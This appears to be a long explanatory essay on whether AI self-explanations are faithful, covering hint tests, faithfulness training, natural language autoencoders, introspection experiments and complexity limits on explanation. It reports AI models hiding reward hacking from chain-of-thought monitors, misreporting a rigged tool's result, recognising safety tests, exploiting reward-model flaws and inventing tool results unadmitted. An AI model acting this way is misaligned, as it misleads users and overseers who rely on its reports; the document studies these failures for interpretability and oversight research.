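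If she wants a second opinion, the omission makes the explanation useless to her. She needs to know whether the chatbot agrees with her brother independently, and the missing remark is the one fact that would tell her. The spam filter's reply that mentioned *free* but not *prize* had the same fault. Even if the explanation is called incomplete rather than unfaithful, it lacks functional integrity for this purpose. A similar omission would also leave someone unable to contest a decision that a model made because of a stray comment in their file.

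A developer who wants to find out what influences a model is better placed than a user, because the developer can generate 16 explanations and read them all. If even one mentions an influence, the developer can test for it. But the faithful@k results suggest that this would work for some opinions and not for hints in the formatting, which developers are least likely to think of.

The tenant can also run a hint test herself by asking the question again without mentioning her brother. She should do this several times, each in a new conversation, because the answer may vary by chance. If the chatbot keeps replying that the landlord must return the deposit, then mentioning her brother probably changed its original answer, which its explanation left out.

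### Judging explanations by whether people can act on them

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a July 2026 opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, argues that researchers should also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. According to the paper, self-explanations are very plausible and may be very useful, even though their faithfulness is doubtful.

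Herrewijnen and colleagues argue, in part, that existing tests of faithfulness suit language models badly. Many of these tests change the input and check whether the output changes. But a model's answer can change because of a missing comma, or by chance when the input is the same. It can also stay the same when it should change. For example, some models still classify a review as positive or negative after researchers have deleted every word that expresses a feeling. These problems are good reasons to repeat each test several times and to include harmless changes for comparison, but not to give up on testing, which Herrewijnen and colleagues do not propose.

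They also doubt that models can report on their own reasoning, because a model generates an explanation by the same process as an answer and has no separate record of how it reached that answer. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for a model's own explanations, which counts against the strongest version of this claim, but the advantage is small enough that the doubt remains reasonable.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose using a language model to put the output of another method into plain words. The credit applicant with −1.8 points for age, for example, would read that her age lowered her score more than anything else. Because the model might invent a cause that the figures do not support, they want software to check its wording against the original figures. They also suggest having a model supply arguments for and against a decision and leaving the decision to a person. A doctor,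 for instance, would see the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

The paper holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and calls actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. Yet it also recommends treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of how the model reasoned. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the need for faithfulness depends on what the explanation is used for. If the tenant uses an argument about wear and tear as a justification, it needs to be right about the law, but she can act on it safely even if it has nothing to do with how the chatbot reached its answer. A statement such as "I would have given the same answer without your brother's opinion" is about the chatbot, so she can act on it safely only if it is true.

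Treating explanations as arguments also assumes that people can tell good arguments from bad ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Their proposals would need trials that measure what people decide, like those with radiologists, but the paper reports none.

### Training models to mention what influenced them

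If models leave influences out of their explanations, training may be able to correct this. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried it in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026) with two models of about 8 billion weights each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.

In one example, researchers ask a model why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researchers insert a word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model might answer instead that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Since nothing else has changed, *secretly* must have caused the new answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

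The models were trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Some models were trained on inserted words and others on hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

The researchers measured the result with Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose 100 insertions changed the answer and 100 did not. If the explanations mention 80 of the first hundred and 20 of the second, the correlation is

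(80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / (100 × 100) = 0.6

The data contained equal numbers of both kinds, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would score zero.

Before training, the scores were close to zero. After training, Llama scored 0.536 on inserted words and 0.664 on hints, while Qwen scored 0.404 and 0.607. The improvement carried over to question sets the models had not trained on, with a best score of 0.691.

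The researchers also tried a simpler kind of training, in which the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They became fairly good at this, but when asked for an explanation they still failed to mention the insertion, and often wrote that the word had made no difference. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence without its explanations getting any better. (The paper prints the same two scores on hints, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, so one pair may be a mistake.)

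The main limitation is that what the models learned applied mostly to the kind of insertion they had seen in training. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on inserted words, but training on hints did not help it with inserted words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A chatbot trained on teachers' opinions might well mention the tenant's brother, but there is little reason to expect it to mention a different kind of influence, such as the order in which she listed her arguments.

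There is also some doubt about what improved. Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions changed the answer, and they did not update these labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that the scores may have risen partly because the models' decisions moved towards the old labels. They did not measure whether the models became worse at answering the questions. Explanations also became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. This avoids false mentions but may remove context that a reader needs. The models did not get their rewards by copying large parts of the question into the explanation.

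### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make explanations worse. During training, a model may find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Developers call this reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

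The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared. Over the same period, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If the number of hacks rose in proportion, for every 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them silent, there would have been 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, even though it had increased.

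The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable Google run, the chain of thought was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty, and the model's references to hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the first run. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

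Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to keep that reasoning faithful. Young reports that Chen and colleagues also trained models with rewards that depended only on the outcome. When the models learned to exploit planted hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, even though the training did not punish them for it.

Cheah and colleagues could give a model less reward for failing to mention a word that influenced its answer, because they had inserted the word and could check whether it changed the answer. Google's accidental penalty had no such check, so a model that hacked without writing about it got more reward than one that wrote about its hack. To reward a model for reporting a shortcut that nobody planted, developers would first have to detect the shortcut without relying on the model's report.

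## Translating a language model's internal state into text

Developers who don't want to rely on a model's own report can look at its activations instead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this while their model Claude was adding 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit. If, for example, the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second determines from 6 and 9 that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95.

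When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written but had to find its own way of doing sums, so its explanation need not match the method it used.

Claude's explanation is fine for a child who wants to check that 36 + 59 is 95, because the school method proves the answer whether or not Claude used it. But the explanation could mislead someone deciding whether to trust Claude to add a column of figures. They would expect mistakes in sums that require carrying, but a bad rough estimate might cause a mistake in a sum that doesn't, such as giving 53 for 12 + 31.

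Claude can therefore do a task without being able to report how, much like Clancey's physicians, who followed rules they could not justify. MYCIN could not explain its tetracycline rule because the program did not contain the reason for it. Whatever made Claude answer 95 is in its weights and activations, but it is difficult to extract in a form that a person can use.

### Attribution graphs and what they miss

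Anthropic found the two paths with an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others and to the answer. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as Texas or "ends in 5". The individual numbers in an activation rarely correspond to a single recognisable thing, so the researchers first trained a second, more readable network to imitate the original, then drew the graph from that network.

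A graph is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes such a test. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed a Texas feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would have been very unlikely to produce that answer if the Texas feature had played no part.

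The imitation is imperfect, so the graph omits part of the computation. Anthropic acknowledged that even on short, simple prompts the method captured only a fraction of what Claude computed. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published graphs like the one for 36 + 59 come from that quarter. These graphs are good evidence that the paths they show exist, but other paths may also have contributed to the answer. Anthropic also acknowledged that a person needed a few hours to make sense of each result, so the method is of little direct use to someone who has just asked a chatbot to explain its answer.

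### From an activation to English and back

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which describes how they trained pairs of language models to put activations into words. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into another form. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English that anyone can read.

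1. The target model, which the researchers want to understand, reads some text. They copy its activation *h* at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word).
2. A second model, the verbalizer, receives *h* where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description *z*.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Its attempt is AR(*z*).
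4. Software measures the distance between *h* and AR(*z*). The reconstructor's weights change to make that distance smaller, and the verbalizer earns more reward for descriptions that led to smaller errors.

The researchers repeat this with activations from a large amount of text. The aim is to

minimise L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here ‖h − AR(z)‖² is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, and E means the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

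FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error was 3, the FVE would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached between 0.6 and 0.8. An outsider who reran Anthropic's public versions for other models got 0.712, according to *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*.

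The formula doesn't require readable English. When the researchers started with plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each, and trained both models on these summaries first. This brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. In the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style it had learned. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that if the descriptions sound like someone thinking aloud, that is partly because Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries that way.

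### Why a false description can score well

Suppose a target model has only two possible activations, one for recipes and one for football reports. The verbalizer writes "a football report" for every recipe and "a recipe" for every football report. The reconstructor learns the swap and rebuilds every activation perfectly, so the FVE is 1 even though every description is false.

A low error guarantees that the description contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to approximate the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the information was hidden in odd word choices. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. But the swapped descriptions would also pass this test, since "une recette" ("a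 recipe") would still stand for football.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, came close to building such a case. The researchers trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) on ordinary summaries and another on summaries they had asked Claude to fill with false statements. A Claude model then checked the NLAs' descriptions against the text given to the target model.

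| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Claims true of the text, before main training | Claims true of the text, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, though one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Training on reconstruction also made the ordinary NLA less accurate. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the FVE depends heavily on that word. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

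The same study has a more reassuring result. When the researchers ended every summary with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, training removed it within 100 rounds because it took up space without helping reconstruction. So training removes statements that are useless to the reconstructor, but it can keep false ones that help.

Šekrst and Geld make a philosophical version of this point. They imagine a state described as being active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of the description identifies the state, and the second explains what it does. The reconstructor may need only the first half. Replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

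Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is some evidence that truth affects the score. But the difference was noisy, and false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, which suggests that relevance also raises the score. All the claims they tested were about the text the model had read, not about its reasoning. Šekrst and Geld are right that a good score cannot establish that a claim about the model's reasoning is true. Researchers need another way to find out how often such claims are true.

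### The tool that returned 492

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool that they had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The answer was correct, but the reply would have misled users about where it came from.

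The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the problem, and then used that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its final answer, it drew on both its earlier result and the tool's 492, but more strongly on the earlier result.

The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the answer was precomputed, because the graph they describe traces where the number came from, not any intention to mislead.

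It is less clear that anyone needed the NLA to think of the explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for their five best guesses. Both models put the precomputed answer first in all ten attempts. (The people who wrote the description knew the cause, which may have made it easier to guess.)

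In another case from the same audit, the NLA was probably more helpful. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. In one example, the NLA's descriptions kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker, even before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. One of the two older Claude models gave this cause as its first guess in nine of ten attempts, but the other did so in only three.

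Ordinary users may benefit from such a discovery without seeing the text that led to it. If Anthropic corrected the training data, users got a model that answered them in their own language. That benefit comes from debugging, and it doesn't give any of them an explanation of an answer they received.

### Does Claude know when researchers are testing it?

The best-known NLA results concern whether a model recognises that it is being tested, a question with no known right answer to check against. Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it has recognised them as tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while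 coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned being tested. In real conversations from users who had agreed to share them, it was below 1%.

To get these figures, the researchers read descriptions at 50 random points in each reply and counted the reply if at least one description referred to a test. An NLA figure of 26% is therefore the share of replies counted, not a measure of how sure the model was. If the 50 points were independent, the rate would reach 26% when only about 0.6% of descriptions mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this way of counting arbitrary and recommend using the figures only for comparison.

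The comparisons do come out as expected. The descriptions mentioned tests more often when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a state associated with being tested, and less often when they pushed the other way. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests also tended to lower the rate. But on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's written reasoning did. Apparently the 50 points mostly missed the short passages where the model wrote that it suspected a test.

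Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they question whether it is a belief about being tested. The state might only register that a prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark, in which case it would respond the same way to either. A safety team needs to know which it is, since a model that detects odd formatting won't necessarily behave differently.

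They also point out that Anthropic's advice to treat the descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them independently is hardest to follow for hidden beliefs and concealed goals, which are what auditors most want an NLA for. The advice works for a language mix-up, because someone can search the training data. Still, even unreliable descriptions can help an auditor with thousands of transcripts decide which ones to examine closely.

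### False details and the choice of layer

The descriptions often contain plainly wrong details. According to one description in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, a passage about Korean history cited a specific chronicle, but the passage did not mention it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about general themes were true, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for finer details. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring themes.

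Anyone can check these errors against the original text, but they can't check errors about the model's reasoning that way. Training against false claims has the same limitation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a university notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, an ordinary NLA had placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with penalties wrote "likely university setting". Limiting the penalties to a short phase of 50 rounds at the end worked better and made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. But the judge's instructions exclude claims about the model's inner state from both rewards and penalties, so this training doesn't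 correct the claims an auditor most needs to trust.

An NLA's descriptions also depend on which layer it reads. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in a reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training. It learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented research paper, and its habits included putting chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor had to discover the motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the network, compared with less than 3% without an NLA. Descriptions from an NLA that read a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

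An auditor who had read only the later layer might have concluded that there was no motive. An auditor who could search the data containing the documents about the invented paper did well without an NLA, because those documents were easy to find. Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA reads 28 layers at once, which helped it detect ideas that show up mainly in early layers. But it still learns to rebuild only one layer, and may leave out anything that doesn't help it rebuild that layer.

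### Knowledge that a model has but does not report

NLAs can sometimes recover information that the model does not give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age group of bloggers, the period of old books and the native language of people writing essays in English. They tried 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. Qwen3-8B seems to pick up this information as it reads, but has trouble using it to answer a question.

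It is uncertain how much of this came from the activations. The verbalizer is a complete language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could draw its own inferences from an activation and describe something the target model never inferred. Someone who only wants to know when a book was written would do better with a better model, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B with the text alone.

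Even when the information is present, finding it depends on where researchers look. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word but never say it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, so someone who checked a single position would usually miss it.

Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests is closer to what an ordinary user might want. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks it could not complete, such as a lookup with a broken tool, and kept the cases where it invented a result and did not admit it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases like "mock license records", which suggest that the model's activations marked the result as made up. Honest transcripts were flagged in the same way only about 1% of the time. A warning based on this test could stop someone from relying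 on a licence check that never happened, without explaining anything else about the model. However, the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare different kinds of NLA.

### Would a description help the tenant?

The tenant from the deposit example wants to know whether mentioning her brother changed the chatbot's answer. Descriptions of the chatbot's activations would probably mention a brother, a landlord and a stained carpet, but she already knows these were in her question.

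Karvonen and colleagues tested whether NLAs provide this kind of information. They first collected puzzling behaviour from real conversations and found its causes by editing the prompts. For instance, the function randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the language model Gemma's answers gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake occurred once in 30 attempts.

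Claude Opus 4.8 then saw a transcript and a proposed edit and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also request NLA descriptions. Neither these descriptions nor two other tools that read activations improved its predictions. Changing the number of requests or the number of words described made no clear difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but almost never connected the two. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA text stated the causal link in only 0.6%. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, since the word "because" does little to help the reconstructor.

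Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result with planted hints. They marked the right answer to each of 30 questions with a black square, put the square next to a wrong answer on the last question, and asked whether an NLA could show that the square had caused the model's mistake. Performance on this test stopped improving after 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

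The tenant's best option is still to ask again without mentioning her brother. The experiment by Karvonen and colleagues is less discouraging for cases where no such edit is possible, such as a suspected hidden goal, but the failure on questions with known answers is a reason for caution in those cases too.

### Can a model notice a state that researchers plant?

If a model had some access to its own activations, another way to find out what it contains would be to ask it. The example of the carried one suggests that it doesn't have this access, at least for arithmetic. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether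 it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in these experiments, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was injected at the most suitable layer and strength. A model that was guessing would hardly ever name the right concept, so some information about the injected pattern reached its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite this work when they say that models can sometimes report what researchers inject.

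Noticing a planted concept may also be easier than explaining an ordinary answer, because the concept is out of place in the conversation. A secret word stands out in a similar way, since it appears nowhere in the prompt. But the brother's opinion is a natural part of the tenant's conversation, and she wants to know how it affected the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for this more useful kind of self-knowledge. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, giving each model data about itself and the same kind of data about the other. If a model could draw on its own internal state, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but it did not. In their experiments with borrowed explanations, Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for a model's own account, so the evidence is mixed. Neither result would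 justify trusting a model's account of how it reached an answer.

### What has reached users

The public can read NLA descriptions for several open models in a demonstration on the website Neuronpedia. In its announcement, Anthropic presents the method as a tool for audits and research and does not mention showing descriptions to people who use Claude. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation at a single layer would take five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduce the computation by averaging neighbouring activations before describing them. Averaging worked for finding invented results, which leave traces over a whole passage, but it made secret words harder to find.

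Developers might also be tempted to train a model until the descriptions of its internal state look harmless. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the model could then learn to produce activations that translate into harmless-looking text without changing its behavior. Google's accidental penalty had a similar effect on written reasoning, so auditors would lose a second source of evidence.

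Most people who have heard of NLAs probably learned of them from the announcement, with its promise to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", or from news reports that repeated the idea. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believes this will treat a description as testimony, and the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence. In the reward-model experiment, that regulator could have cleared the model after reading descriptions of the wrong layer.

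## A proof that short explanations cannot be complete

Some developers publish their language models' weights and code, which together give a complete account of each model because anyone with enough hardware can use them to work out how it will respond to any input. The problem is their length. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person reading English day and night for a year would get through about 4 billion bits. (A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a letter takes about seven bits.) A small model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, has 56 billion bits, which would take 14 years to read at that rate.

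Someone might hope to condense those 14 years into a page. Suzuki and Wang prove that this has limits, because four conditions cannot all hold together:

- The system works in a complex environment, where no short program produces the right outputs.
- The system performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.

Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so the proof uses shortness instead. Suzuki and Wang assume that people cannot interpret an explanation that is too long to read.

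### The inequality

The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of 10,000 ones in a row, which a one-line program can print. A short program can also produce the digits of π, even though they look random. A string of coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. Fewer than one such string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The theorem uses a conditional version, C(*y* | *x*), the length of the shortest program that produces the output *y* from the input *x*.

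Performance is measured by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability the system assigned to the right output. If that probability was 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its logarithm is 3 bits. Lower is better, and the logarithm is 0 bits when the system assigns probability 1 to the right output.

In this paper, an explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. The explanation must therefore be complete as well as true. The spam filter's explanation about the word *prize* is true but would fail because it does not determine how the filter treats other messages.

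With Q for the probabilities the system gives and ℓ for the length of the explanation in bits, the theorem is

E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

Here E is the average over inputs X and right outputs Y, and c is a constant that does not depend on the system. Up to the constant and the small logarithmic term, log perplexity plus explanation length must be at least the complexity of the right outputs.

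The proof treats the explanation as part of a message. Suppose Ann wants to send Bob the right answer to a question he already has.

1. Ann sends Bob the explanation of the system. From it he can calculate how probable the system considers each possible answer.
2. Both of them use these probabilities to build the same code, in which likely answers get short codewords. An answer with probability Q needs about −log Q bits.
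3. Ann sends the codeword for the right answer, and Bob decodes it.

The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoding program together describe the answer, so their combined length is at least the answer's complexity, which is the length of its shortest description. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.

### A chatbot for telephone numbers

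Suppose a chatbot gives out the telephone numbers of a million people, each with ten digits that the phone company assigned at random. Each number takes 33.2 bits, so the whole list takes 33.2 million bits. The inequality holds for any input, including a request for all million numbers at once. The table leaves out the constant and the logarithmic term, which is only about 50 bits here.

| Chatbot | Complexity of the right numbers | Log perplexity | Shortest possible complete explanation |
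|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right number | 33.2 million bits | 0 | 33.2 million bits |
| Gives each right number with probability 1/2 | 33.2 million bits | 1 million bits | 32.2 million bits |
| Makes up ten digits at random | 33.2 million bits | 33.2 million bits | 0 |

A complete explanation of the accurate chatbot has to contain the directory in some form, and would take three days and nights to read. The third chatbot can be completely explained in one line, "It picks ten random digits", but the chatbot is useless for finding anyone's number.

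Suppose instead that the job is to draw lottery numbers. The outputs are as complex as before, but the third chatbot does this job as well as any system could, and its one-line explanation is still complete. Unpredictable outputs therefore don't make a long explanation necessary unless the environment also follows a rule that takes a long time to state, as the directory does.

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the standard result that the average complexity of the outputs is at least their entropy, and exceeds it by at most about the complexity of the rule that generates them. Entropy is the average log perplexity of the best possible system. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the complexity of the rule. The gap between entropy and complexity can still be enormous. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald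 and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a source with only two possible messages, which has an entropy of at most 1 bit even if each message is as complex as a novel.

Suzuki and Wang show that the inequality fails if it uses the complexity of the rule directly. A tiny change in the probabilities of two outputs can make a rule arbitrarily complex, but a system that ignores the change will still perform almost perfectly and can have a short complete explanation.

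### Are real environments like the directory?

Nobody can calculate how complex the right answers to users' questions are, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general. Compression software gives an upper estimate, but there may always be a shorter program that nobody has found. Suzuki and Wang instead hypothesize that there is probably no short program that generates text well, because text generators were poor until they became very large. This seems likely, since a chatbot that answers questions about birthdays, drug doses and tenancy law needs many facts that no short rule would generate.

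The size of the weights does not reliably measure this, because a network may use far more bits than its behaviour requires. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 25 billion bits, or about six years of reading. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a different random task and found only about 0.8 bits per weight, which would reduce the same model's capacity to a little over a year of reading.

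Both figures come from models with far fewer than 7 billion weights. They also measure how much a model can memorise, and a model trained on ordinary text may hold less incompressible information. Still, even a hundredth of the lower figure would take five days to read.

### How strong is the bound for one answer?

The complexity of an output can't exceed its length by more than a small amount, because a program can always contain the output and print it. A yes-or-no decision, such as the refusal of CK's phone contract, therefore has a complexity of about 1 bit. The constant c is negative and its magnitude is much larger than 1 bit, so the inequality holds for such a decision with any explanation. As Grünwald and Vitányi note, the theory is only meaningful for strings of growing length.

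A 200-word reply takes up just under 8,000 bits. Even if it were incompressible, an explanation of about 200 words would satisfy the inequality. The theorem thus never rules out a complete explanation of one answer if the explanation is about as long as the answer.

For a system without randomness, such an explanation always exists, because stating the output is enough. "The system refuses this application" lets anyone calculate the probability of every output for that application (1 for refusal and 0 for approval). This explanation is completely faithful by Suzuki and Wang's definition, but the applicant learns nothing from it. They want to know what would have changed the decision, and that depends on how the system responds to other inputs.

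Suzuki and Wang note that the theorem can also cover a system's internal states, if these count as part of the output. Including them makes the bound stronger for a single answer. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations, at 16 bits each, computes about 2 million bits per token. If the activations were hard to compress, a complete account of one token would take more than four hours to read. But a tenant who wants to know whether mentioning her brother changed the chatbot's answer doesn't need most of that information.

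The theorem matters more to people who are responsible for a whole system, such as auditors and regulators. An explanation of everything the telephone chatbot does must contain a million numbers, even if the explanation of each reply is short.

### Is a long explanation always unreadable?

Suzuki and Wang anticipate the objection that a long explanation can be easy to follow if it is repetitive. For example, anyone can understand the string 01 written out a million times. They answer that a regular explanation always has a short equivalent, such as the instruction to repeat 01 a million times, so where the theorem rules out short explanations, it also rules out long, regular ones.

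This answer is correct, but people can also use a long explanation without reading all of it. A printed telephone directory has no pattern that would let it be shortened, yet callers used one for decades by opening it at the right page. Doctors using MYCIN likewise asked for the rule they needed instead of reading all 400. A model's weights are unreadable for the additional reason that no part of them can be looked up to answer a particular question.

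The length of an explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. "It reads numbers from this year's directory" is a complete explanation of the telephone chatbot for anyone who owns the directory. The theorem still holds because the program that interprets this explanation would have to contain the directory, and the constant c allows for the length of that program. In practice, experts who share much background knowledge may need much shorter explanations than the raw figures indicate.

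In another respect, shortness is too easy a test, because a short explanation can take too long to follow. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation. For example, a short program that computes the digits of π is a complete explanation of the billionth digit, but nobody could work out that digit from it by hand.

### Rao's complexity gap

A year earlier, Rao (2025) had proved a simpler result in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao treats a model as a function *f* and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that approximates it. According to the complexity gap theorem, if the complexity of *g* is lower than that of *f* by more than a constant, the two functions disagree on at least one input.

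Suppose *f* and *g* agreed on every input. They would then be the same function, so the short program for *g* would also compute *f*. This is a contradiction, because *f* has no program that short.

Whether a short explanation can be complete depends on the complexity of the model's behaviour, not on how its developers wrote the model down. The spam filter has three weights and a threshold, yet the sentence "A message goes to spam if it contains *prize* and not *meeting*" matches the filter's verdict on every message.

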